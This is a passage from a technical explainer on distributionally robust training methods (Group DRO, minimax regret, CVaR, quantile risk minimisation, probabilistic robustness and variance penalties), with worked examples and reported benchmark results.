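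After fine-tuning, the average word error rate over five languages was 8.9% for equal weights and 9.1% for Group DRO without a penalty. With the penalty, it was 8.6%, 8.4% and 8.6% for τ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Pure worst-case training was therefore worse than equal weighting, while moderate reweighting helped. However, the codebooks are different prediction tasks on the same recordings, so the experiment provides little evidence about protection against a new source of data.

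### The original experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets that each contain a misleading association. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model classifies celebrities by hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so the model may rely on them. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

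They fine-tuned ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both standard networks at the time, first with the usual settings and then with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. All figures are test accuracies.

| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
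| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example in every group. A model with almost no training loss has close to the lowest possible average and worst-group risk on the training data, so the two objectives no longer conflict. Accuracy differed between groups only on test data. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that Group DRO gave no improvement in this setting. That fits the results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was already 17 points higher than that of average-risk training.

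The strong penalty, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, discouraged large parameters and stopped the network from fitting every example. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even in training, while Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Regularisation therefore doesn't protect the worst group by itself. It helped Group DRO by forcing a trade-off between groups. On MultiNLI, early stopping served the same purpose, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

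The model still overfitted small groups. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is its number of training examples and C is a constant, so that smaller groups would get more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too high, the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones. C therefore controls how strongly small groups are protected, which η does not do in a fully converged convex problem.

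In all these experiments, the test groups were also in the training data. The results show that Group DRO can protect against a change in the groups' proportions, but testing whether it protects against an unseen domain requires a different benchmark, such as the wildlife photographs of iWildCam or the DomainBed collection.

### Does reweighting beat balanced data?

A much simpler method is to sample every group equally often and keep the weights fixed. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as Group DRO. In the two-domain example, those weights are equal. In general, finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem, and for non-convex losses they may not exist. Their counterexample has two data points and a compromise solution with a worst loss of 0.6. Minimising the average loss under any fixed weighting gives a solution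 that fits one point well but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

When they tuned each method separately, balanced sampling achieved most of the improvement on images but failed on text.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Balanced sampling, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

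Later comparisons are also mixed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares Group DRO with DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on a subsample with balanced groups. DFR was the better choice on Waterbirds, where its average accuracy was 97.0% compared with Group DRO's 92.7%, and its worst-group accuracy was about the same (90.2% compared with 90.6%). On CelebA, however, DFR's worst-group accuracy was only 80.7%, while Group DRO's was 89.3%.

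*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) compares REMIND, a method that uses Group DRO, with a baseline of similar size that weights groups by the inverse of their frequency, using medical data. In four of six settings, the two methods' worst-group accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. REMIND was ahead by 3.1 and 6.5 points in the other two, both using a US health survey. The larger gap came from a version of the survey data designed to make some groups harder to predict than others. This fits the theory, since balancing corrects for a group's size but not its difficulty. On this evidence, balanced training is a reasonable first choice, and Group DRO is worth trying if some groups still do badly.

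### Noise in the worst group

A group can have high loss because the model underfits it or because no model could predict it well. Group DRO treats both cases the same way, so in the earlier example, noise with a variance of 40 in domain B moved the worst-case prediction from 5 to 7. With a variance of 60, the prediction moves to 8, while minimising the largest regret still gives 5.

| Objective | Prediction c | Risk in A | Risk in B | Average risk |
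|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1 | 1 | 141 | 15 |
| Largest regret | 5 | 25 | 85 | 31 |
| Largest risk | 8 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Moving the prediction from 5 to 8 lowers the risk in B by 21 and raises it in A by 39, although A occurs nine times as often. This trade-off worsens as noise increases. With a noise variance of v, the worst-case prediction is 5 + v/20, up to a limit of 10. At a variance of 100 or more, Group DRO gives A no weight.

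Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this in DRO methods that have no group labels and give more weight to examples with high losses. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, two such methods had lower and much less stable accuracy than ERM, both on average and in the worst demographic group. After the team removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen because an ERM model fitted them badly, both methods became stable and performed well. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods unstable again but barely affected ERM. The removal may also have discarded genuine but unusual cases, so the label-flipping test is clearer evidence.

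Group DRO is less exposed to single labelling errors, because a mislabelled example can't gain weight independently of its group, but a group with many wrong labels can still gain weight. Jo and colleagues point out that Waterbirds has this problem, because it labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. With the labels corrected, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 90.6% on the original dataset. Some of the apparent worst-group errors on the original dataset were therefore predictions that disagreed with incorrect labels.

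### Training on regret

Agarwal and Zhang's minimax regret optimisation replaces each domain's risk with its regret:

min over f of max over g of [R_g(f) − R_g*],

where R_g* is the lowest attainable risk in domain g. The algorithm hardly changes. Instead of multiplying a group's weight by exp(ηℓ), it multiplies it by exp(η(ℓ − R_g*)), so a group gains weight only relative to what is achievable.

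The main difficulty is that R_g* is unknown. If the developer estimates B's noise at 20 instead of 60, the objective counts the other 40 as avoidable and the prediction moves from 5 to 7. An error that is the same for every domain does not affect the solution, because it leaves the comparison between domains unchanged. Konti and colleagues proved more generally that errors in the estimates affect the solution only through their spread.

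Konti and colleagues' application shows why regret can be useful in medicine. Patients often have different combinations of tests, and a group with fewer tests may have a higher loss simply because the model has less information. To estimate the lowest attainable loss for each group, they trained separate models on that group and measured the models' loss on patients left out of training. They then subtracted a margin for uncertainty from each estimate, so that an overestimate wouldn't hide a group that could still improve.

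In the version of the health survey designed to give groups different attainable losses, the regret-based method had a worst-group accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 62.8% for REMIND, and a largest regret of 0.278, compared with 0.299. The method also encourages sharing across groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using regret. Further experiments suggest that using regret helps when the attainable losses differ between groups and can be estimated reliably.

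The method did worse on heart-disease data from four hospitals when each hospital had its own set of measurements. Its largest regret was 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the other methods. Attainable loss is hardest to estimate for small groups, which most need protection. One hospital had only 123 patients, and the uncertainty margin reduced its estimated attainable loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so the objective treated most of that hospital's loss as avoidable. Konti and colleagues consider such unreliable estimates a likely cause of the poor result.

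Regret is also open to an ethical objection. A model that makes many errors in a hospital with poor tests may have no regret there, but the patients still receive bad predictions. If a developer can collect better measurements in that hospital, its high raw risk is useful information even though retraining can't reduce it. Minimising regret is also not automatically an improvement, since in Agarwal and Zhang's example it selects what is arguably the worse model.

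### When the worst training domain is the wrong guide

Measuring risk or regret in the training domains does not establish which of those domains a new one will resemble. If a third domain has a target of t, the worst-case prediction of 5 has a lower squared error there than the average-case prediction of 1 only if t is above 3. For a target of 20, the squared errors are 225 and 361, so protecting B reduces the error. For a target of 0.5, they are 20.25 and 0.25, so protecting B increases it.

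In *Topology-Aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Qiao and Peng (2023) make this objection to Group DRO and propose using the relations between domains to set the weights. They build a graph that links similar domains. In a weather dataset, for example, the graph could link neighbouring US states. Domains that often lie on the shortest path between other domains get higher reference weights. Training then uses the mixture of domains with the highest risk after subtracting a penalty for moving away from these weights. A strong penalty keeps the weights near the reference, and a penalty of zero gives Group DRO.

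If no map is available, they build the graph from the data by extracting features with an ERM model and measuring distances between domains along the data manifold. This requires no information about the test domains, but it assumes that the domains most central in training will also be important for unseen ones. A new rural hospital might resemble the one rural hospital at the edge of the graph, whose reference weight would be low.

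The version based on a physical map avoids some of this uncertainty by counting paths from training domains to test domains. Qiao and Peng report that it improves on the best previous method by 9.56%. However, it requires the locations of the test domains on the map, which is more information than domain generalisation normally allows. A developer who knows which region a product will enter next may have this information, but a comparison with a method that doesn't use it isn't like for like.

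### Changes within a group

Group DRO also assumes that each group will look the same in use as it did in training. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the smallest group in CelebA, blond men, so that all of them wore glasses in the test data and none did in the training data. The four groups were defined as before, but Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original dataset to 59.8%.

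One remedy is a hierarchical uncertainty set with two levels. At the upper level, the adversary can choose any mixture of groups, as in Group DRO. At the lower level, it can also move each example a limited distance in the network's feature space without changing its label. The limit is ε/√n_g for a group of n_g training examples, so the adversary can move examples farther in small groups, whose training examples are less likely to represent the whole group. At each training step, the algorithm moves an example's features in the direction that raises its loss, then uses the higher loss to update the group weights and the model.

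| Dataset with a changed minority group | Group DRO, worst group | Hierarchical set, worst group | Group DRO, average | Hierarchical set, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 65.9% | 71.8% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds | 91.7% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CelebA | 59.8% | 72.1% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

The gain on CelebA is large compared with the loss of about one point in average accuracy. On the unchanged datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other, so the extra protection did little harm there. But the hierarchical method was still far less accurate for blond men with glasses than it had been on the original test, so moving features a short distance can't fully replace photographs of the missing kind.

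Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, take a similar approach but penalise the adversary for moving data instead of setting a maximum distance. The size of the penalty is set by γ, and lower values give more protection. A high γ keeps the data near their original positions, so the method approaches Group DRO, while a low γ allows more movement and makes the method more conservative.

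They tested the new method on the Adult income dataset, with groups defined by race and income, and changed the mix of education levels between training and test. Worst-group accuracy was 61%, compared with 56% for Group DRO, and accuracy averaged equally over the groups was 71%, compared with 70%. The worst-group results varied between runs by about six points for the new method and four for Group DRO, so the worst-group gain is uncertain. When they varied the education mix more widely, the gap grew, with worst-group accuracies of 60–63% for the new method and 40–45% for Group DRO. Results hardly changed as γ went from 0.0001 to 8, so γ is easy to set but gave users little control over the trade-off within this range.

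### Groups defined by difficulty

Group DRO needs a way to divide the data into groups, and difficulty can define them if no other labels are available. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use this idea to train language models on mathematics problems. In their baseline, GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from which attempts earn a higher reward than the others. GRPO samples problems uniformly and allots the same number of attempts to each, so many attempts go to problems the model can already solve.

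Panaganti and colleagues sort problems into bins by how often the model has recently solved them. As the model improves, problems move between bins, but only after crossing a boundary by a set margin, so chance results don't keep moving them back and forth. One method, Prompt-GDRO, gives more weight to bins with a high average loss. It uses the average so that a bin doesn't gain weight merely because it contains many problems. The weighting corresponds to a softened worst-group objective, similar to Group DRO with a KL penalty, so it doesn't put all the weight on one bin.

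A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, varies how many attempts the model makes at each problem from bin to bin, while keeping the overall average fixed. The analysis suggests making the number of attempts proportional to the square root of the learning signal's variance. A bin with four times the variance would get twice as many attempts per problem.

The experiments trained three sizes of Qwen3 base model on about 14,100 problems and measured pass@8, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. The figures are relative gains over GRPO, not percentage points.

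| Model size | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 9.74% | 10.64% |
| 4 billion parameters | 13.13% | 10.59% |
| 8 billion parameters | 8.96% | 9.20% |

These gains are in overall performance, so they don't show a trade-off between the average and the worst case. The weighting seems to work mainly by focusing training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The model may learn nothing from the hardest problems, because if every attempt fails, all get the same reward and GRPO has no better attempt to learn from. A problem with a wrong answer key would stay among the hardest however good the model became, and any extra weight on it would be wasted, much like the weight Group DRO gives to noise in domain B.

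## Guarding against most domains instead of all

Group DRO protects the worst known domain, however rare it is. A developer who can accept failure in a few unusual domains can instead aim for good performance in a chosen share of all domains, such as 90%. Eastwood and colleagues developed a training method for this aim, called quantile risk minimisation.

They assume that domains are random draws from a distribution over possible domains. In medicine, this could be a distribution over the hospitals that might buy a model, or over the changes one hospital might make to its equipment. A model has one risk in each domain, so drawing a domain at random also draws a risk. The α-quantile of a model's risk is the smallest level t for which

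P(Rₑ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

and the method looks for the model f with the lowest such level. If the 0.9-quantile is 0.3, the model's risk is at most 0.3 in at least nine domains out of ten. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case and α = 0.5 minimises the median risk, which is the same as minimising the average if the mean and median coincide for every candidate model.

To estimate the quantile, the developer needs only the model's risk at each hospital, which they can estimate from data, and doesn't have to describe how the hospitals differ. A Wasserstein ball requires a distance between distributions, and two hospitals can differ in ways that no simple distance captures.

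### What the quantile leaves out

In the two-domain example, A occurs 90% of the time, so at α = 0.9 only the risk in A counts and the best prediction is c = 0. Just above 0.9, B counts as well and the best prediction jumps to 5. No value of α gives 2, 3 or 4.

The prediction c = 0 is also a bad compromise. Its average risk is 10 and its largest risk is 100, compared with 9 and 81 for the average-case prediction, c = 1. Guarding against 90% of domains is therefore worse here than average-case training on both average and worst-case risk. The quantile does not depend on how large the risks in the excluded tail are. If B's target were 1,000 instead of 10, the best prediction at α = 0.9 would still be 0, even though its squared error in B would be a million.

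Conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes the tail because it averages the risk over the worst 1 − λ fraction of domains. Setting λ = 0 gives the average over all domains, and λ = 1 gives the worst case. At λ = 0.5 and c = 2, for example, the worst half consists of all the domains in B (10% of the total), each with a risk of 64, and enough domains from A to make up the other 40%, each with a risk of 4. The CVaR is (0.1 × 64 + 0.4 × 4)/0.5 = 16.

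Minimising CVaR is a form of DRO in which the adversary can multiply each domain's share by up to 1/(1 − λ). This raises B's share from 0.1 to at most 0.1/(1 − λ). The best prediction, c, is ten times that share, or 1/(1 − λ), until c reaches 5.

| Objective | Prediction c | Average risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, λ = 0 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| CVaR, λ = 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 64 |
| CVaR, λ = 0.75 | 4 | 18 | 36 |
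| CVaR, λ = 0.8 or more | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Quantile, α above 0.9 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

CVaR moves smoothly between the average and the worst case, but the prediction does not change evenly with λ. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 moves the prediction by 1, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 moves it by 3.

Leaving out the tail can help if the tail contains errors. Suppose a third domain, with a target of 100, has probability 0.001, taken from A. At α = 0.99, the quantile excludes this domain, and the best prediction is still 5. At λ = 0.99, the domain makes up a tenth of the worst 1%, so minimising CVaR moves the prediction to 10 and raises the risk in A from 25 to 100. Minimising the quantile therefore gives the better model if the third domain's data are faulty, but gives no protection against that domain if they are genuine.

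CVaR also uses less of the data as λ rises, because low-risk domains drop out of the average. Singh and colleagues saw signs of this when they predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, treating each season as a domain, training on one year and testing on the next. With four training domains, any λ of 0.75 or more leaves only the highest-risk domain in the calculation at each step. The team compared models trained for one fixed λ with a single model that takes λ as an input, so that a user can set it later. At high λ, the single model did better than the models trained for exactly those values, even though the fixed models should have been the best attainable. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the data that CVaR discards, since a model that covers every λ can also learn from the domains included at lower values.

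### Estimating the quantile

A developer knows the risks only in the training domains and has to estimate the quantile from them. The algorithm that Eastwood and colleagues propose repeats four steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss in each training domain.
2. Centre a bell curve on each of these risks and average the curves into one smooth distribution, a technique known as kernel density estimation.
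3. Find the α-quantile of the smooth distribution.
4. Adjust the model to lower that quantile.

Without the smoothing, the estimated distribution would end at the largest training risk, as if no new domain could be worse than the worst training domain. The bell curves extend the tail beyond that point, and wider curves extend it further. Their default width is (4/(3m))^0.2 times the standard deviation of the risks, where m is the number of training domains. This factor is 0.92 for two domains, 0.67 for ten and 0.35 for the 243 cameras of iWildCam. With few domains, the shape of the tail therefore comes largely from the choice of curve rather than the data.

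Smoothing can greatly change which model the method selects. The simplest version fits a single normal distribution to the risks, and its α-quantile is

average risk + z × standard deviation of the risks,

where z is 0 at α = 0.5 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. In the two-domain example, the average risk is (c − 1)² + 9 and the standard deviation is 30 − 6c for c up to 5, so the best prediction is c = 1 + 3z. That gives 1 at α = 0.5, 2 at 0.63, 4 at 0.84 and 5 at 0.91. These are the same predictions as for a chi-square ball of radius z².

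The jump from 0 to 5 has disappeared, but α no longer has its exact meaning. At c = 4, the fitted 0.84-quantile is 24, while the true quantile is 16, which is the risk in A. The smoothed method penalises variation between domains, and in this example it behaves much more like CVaR than like the quantile it estimates.

At very high α, the penalty can favour a model that is worse in every known domain. Suppose two kinds of domain are equally common, and one model has risks of 1 and 2 in them while another has a risk of 3 in both. Under the normal fit, the first model's quantile is 1.5 + 0.5z and the second's is 3, so the second wins once z exceeds 3, or α exceeds about 0.9987. Group DRO would never make this choice. The choice is reasonable only if variation between the known domains suggests that a new domain could be much worse than either. Eastwood and colleagues have this kind of case in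 mind, and they prove that under certain conditions the method recovers the causal predictor as α approaches 1.

### How many domains α requires

α is the probability of success in a new domain only if the training domains and the new one are random draws from the same distribution, and there are many training domains. Eastwood and colleagues prove a bound with two errors. The error in the level of risk shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, while the error in α shrinks only as the number of domains grows. For example, a million more scans from the same ten hospitals would help estimate the risk in those hospitals more precisely, but not how often the risk is higher in other hospitals.

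If the domains are hospitals and a developer picks ten at random, there is a 35% chance that none is among the worst 10%. The developer needs 29 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 10%, and 299 for the same chance of including at least one of the worst 1%. Even with 100 hospitals, an estimated success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. These figures apply to a model fixed in advance. Training selects the model that looks best on the sampled hospitals, so its apparent success rate will tend to be too high.

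In a simulated regression problem with 1,000 domains of 200,000 examples each, α worked as intended. At each quantile the team examined, the model trained for that quantile had the lowest risk. The estimates became less accurate as the team reduced the number of domains.

Their experiment with coloured digits had only two training domains, and they tried values of α from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. No feasible number of domains could confirm a failure rate that low, so α only set the strength of a penalty. Starting from an ERM model, the method reached 71.4% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 29.0% for Group DRO, although they chose every method's settings by its performance in that same domain.

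Eastwood and colleagues tested their method on the DomainBed collection, where each dataset has four or six domains, and chose α using held-out data from the training domains. Their method's accuracy averaged 64.1% over five datasets, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 60.9% for Group DRO. CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features across domains, did slightly better at 64.6%. They acknowledge that α has a less precise meaning when there are few domains. Tuning it can still be worthwhile, but setting it to 0.9 on four domains doesn't justify a promise that the model will succeed in nine hospitals out of ten.

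### Results on photographs and molecules

Two of the 2022 experiments had enough test domains to compare whole distributions of risk. On iWildCam, the models trained on 243 cameras had these risks on the 48 test cameras:

| Method | Mean risk | Median risk | 90% quantile | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
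| α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

With α = 0.90, the mean risk was 25% lower than with ERM, so the protection didn't worsen average performance. Group DRO had higher mean and largest risks than ERM, even though it is designed to reduce the largest risk. Its protection of the worst training cameras evidently didn't carry over to the worst test cameras.

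Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the mean may be low because 48 test cameras are too few to be representative, or because test domains in this family of benchmarks tend to be harder than training domains. If the test cameras were harder, the result doesn't show that protection would leave average performance no worse on cameras like the original 243.

Training at a given α didn't always give the lowest risk at the matching quantile. Training at α = 0.90 gave the lowest 90% quantile, but it also gave a lower 75% quantile than training at α = 0.75 (1.26 compared with 1.50). The largest risk didn't fall steadily as α rose, and at α = 0.75 it was higher than for ERM. One camera is about 2% of the test set, so results for the extreme tail depend on one or two cameras. Training at α = 0.25, which rewards a model only for its best quarter of domains, was clearly harmful, with a mean risk of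 2.03 and a median of 2.70.

The other dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, is for predicting properties of molecules. It has 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains, with an average of only 3.6 examples each. Here protection slightly reduced average performance.

| Method | Mean risk | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| α = 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
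| α = 0.90 | 0.052 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 7.16 |

Training at α = 0.99 cut the largest risk by more than half and raised the mean risk by about 4%, but nearly all of the benefit is in the most extreme 1% of domains. The largest risk comes from a single domain out of more than 43,000, and if that domain is of typical size, the figure depends on three or four molecules. With so few examples per domain, it is also hard to distinguish a difficult domain from a difficult molecule, so the result may be as much evidence about protecting hard examples as about protecting domains.

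### Most alterations instead of all

The same idea can replace adversarial training, which protects a model against the most damaging small alteration of each input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) requires a model to classify an input correctly under most permitted alterations, such as 99% of them, and lets it fail on the rest.

They train with CVaR because the quantile is hard to minimise directly. CVaR is never lower than the quantile at the same level, and no convex upper bound on the quantile is tighter. It also has a convenient formula. If L is the loss on a randomly altered input, its CVaR at level λ is the smallest value, over all thresholds a, of

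a + E[max(L − a, 0)]/(1 − λ).

For each training image, the algorithm draws random alterations and moves the threshold until about a fraction 1 − λ of the losses lie above it. It then adjusts the model to reduce the losses above the threshold. Adversarial training takes considerably more computation because it has to search for the most damaging alteration of each image.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The attack in the table searches for the most damaging alteration. The last column gives the share of images that a model classified correctly under at least 99% of random alterations. PGD and DALE are forms of adversarial training.

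| Training method | Unaltered images | Under attack | 99% of random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The new method lost about half a point of ordinary accuracy, while PGD lost ten. On random alterations it beat the best alternative, DALE, by 5.65 points, although the paper's text reports a lead of more than six. It did slightly worse than ERM under deliberate attack, so it offered no protection there. The method is therefore suitable for handling sensor noise, but not for systems that someone has a reason to fool.

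The benefit also depends on how much adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, PGD's ordinary accuracy was only 0.21 points lower than ERM's. The new method beat PGD by just 0.20 points on random alterations, but its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for PGD. A developer would have little reason to give up PGD's worst-case protection there.

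Robey and colleagues also explain why guarding against most alterations can add so little error. They analyse two classes of data, each with a round normal distribution in d dimensions. If a classifier may fail on a fixed fraction of alterations, however small, its extra error compared with the best ordinary classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The extra error doesn't vanish as d grows if the classifier must handle every alteration.

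In a space with many dimensions, a random alteration hardly moves the input in any particular direction. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers. If alterations are drawn evenly from a ball in a space with 3,072 dimensions, 99% of them move the image towards a given flat boundary by less than about 4% of the ball's radius. A classifier that has to handle only those 99% needs a small margin, while one that has to handle every alteration needs a margin as wide as the full radius.

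This argument doesn't automatically apply to domains. A new scanner may brighten every image in the same way, which is a large shift in one direction rather than a random mixture of thousands of tiny ones. Failures across domains are also shared less evenly among patients. A model that fails on 1% of random alterations gives each patient a small chance of such an error, but when a model fails in 1% of hospitals, the patients of those hospitals bear all of the errors for as long as it is in use.

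### Whether domains have a distribution

Quantile risk minimisation depends on a probability distribution over domains, and so do the guarantees of Dwork and colleagues and of Li, Xu and colleagues. Singh and colleagues object to this assumption, drawing on Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be used in a region where 10% of patients have a disease or in one where 30% do. To act on these probabilities, the developer should treat the next patient as having a 20% chance of the disease. The distribution over regions then reduces to a single distribution over patients, and doubt about where the model will be used no longer affects the decision. Singh and colleagues conclude that assuming a distribution over domains is equivalent to assuming that training and deployment data come from the same distribution,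 the assumption that domain generalisation was meant to drop. Giving every domain the same probability doesn't help, because that is also a precise claim and doesn't express ignorance. Walley's alternative is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions with no weights on its members.

The objection is strongest against average-case training, which depends only on the merged distribution. Quantiles and CVaR over domains also depend on how errors are spread across them. In Dwork and colleagues' extreme case, a classifier fails completely in a quarter of domains. It has the same error on the merged distribution as a classifier that is wrong in a quarter of cases in every domain, but their CVaRs differ for any λ above zero. Someone who fully trusts the probabilities might reply that only the average should matter. Whether that is right depends on whether errors concentrated in a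 few hospitals are worse than the same number spread over all of them, which is more an ethical question than a statistical one.

CVaR can also be interpreted in a way that is close to Walley's own approach. At λ = 0.5 in the two-domain example, it is the worst case over all mixtures in which B's share is between 0 and 20%, and it assigns no weights to those mixtures. The developer still needs the 10% figure as a starting point, but it only has to be right to within a factor of two.

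For some products, the distribution over domains can come from how the developer collects the data. Eastwood and colleagues suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data with the desired α, and then deploying the model in all US hospitals. The probability then describes how the hospitals were selected rather than anyone's beliefs, so Walley's objection is much weaker. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this would be slow and expensive and wouldn't cover hospitals that open later.

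The objection stands when the training and future domains are not random draws from the same pool, as with the engineer who has only European records. Eastwood and colleagues reply that other methods also rely on assumptions that are hard to justify and impossible to test, such as that only certain kinds of shift can occur. This criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to think that hospitals inside and outside Europe are random draws from the same pool. The engineer can still use α or λ to make the model more cautious, but shouldn't present either as the probability that the model will work.

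## Invariance penalties and the features they discard

Even without a distribution over domains, an engineer can check how the hospitals in the training data differ. If the link between a lab test and a disease varies between them, it may vary more elsewhere, so it is safer for the model to rely on that test less. An invariance penalty encourages this by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the differences between the training domains. When this term has a large weight, the model stops using unstable features altogether, even in domains where they would have helped.

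### A stable cause and an unstable effect

The regression model that Eastwood and colleagues used is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose Y is the severity of a disease, X₁ is a patient's exposure to its cause, and X₂ is a lab test for it:

Y = X₁ + N, X₂ = Y + test noise.

X₁ has variance 1, N (everything else that affects severity) has variance 2, and the test noise has variance s. Only s differs between hospitals, because it depends on their equipment.

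If a predictor puts weight w on X₂, its best weight on X₁ is 1 − w. Its mean squared error is then 2(1 − w)² + sw², where the first term comes from N and the second from the test noise. Training at s = 1 gives w = 2/3 and an error of 0.67. The causal predictor, which ignores X₂, has an error of 2 in every hospital.

In a new hospital, the full predictor's risk is 2/9 + 4s/9, where s is the test's noise variance divided by its training level. If the variance doubles, the risk is 1.11. Discarding the test gives a risk of 2, so it reduces risk only if s is greater than 4.

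Even then, a smaller weight would be better than none. For a known s, the best weight is 2/(2 + s), which shrinks as the test gets noisier but never reaches zero. At s = 4, the full predictor and the causal predictor both have a risk of 2, while a weight of 1/3 gives a risk of 1.33.

Raising α in quantile risk minimisation lowers the weight within this range. For any fixed weight above zero, the risk rises with s, so the α-quantile of the risk is the risk at the α-quantile of s. If s is at most 1 in half of hospitals and at most 4 in 95% of them, α = 0.5 gives a weight of 2/3 and α = 0.95 gives 1/3. The weight approaches zero only if s has no upper limit and α approaches 1.

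### Penalising differences in risk

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020). It minimises

Σ Rₑ + β Var(Rₑ),

the sum of the training domains' risks plus β times their variance. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training with equal weight on each domain, while a very large β forces the risks to be equal.

Suppose the training data come from two hospitals with s = 0.5 and s = 1.5. Their risks differ by w², so they are equal only if the model ignores X₂. The table gives the β that produces each weight, and the penalty needed if the standard deviation of the risks replaces their variance.

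| Weight on X₂ | β (variance) | Penalty (standard deviation) | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 4 | Risk at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.33 | 108 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 700 | 28 | 1.32 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| 0 | no finite value | no finite value | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first step, from 0.67 to 0.50, raises the risk at s = 1 by only 0.08 and lowers it at s = 4 by 0.50. The last step, from 0.20 to 0, raises the risk in all three columns and would lower it only if s exceeded 18. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore comes well before the model becomes fully invariant.

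The standard deviation is the easier penalty to interpret. In this example, the value of s for which the model is optimal rises by 1 with each increase of 4. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proposed this change because they considered the theory behind V-REx inadequate. They also offer a way to tune the penalty. Their objective has the same form as both DRO with a small chi-square ball and the normal approximation to the quantile.

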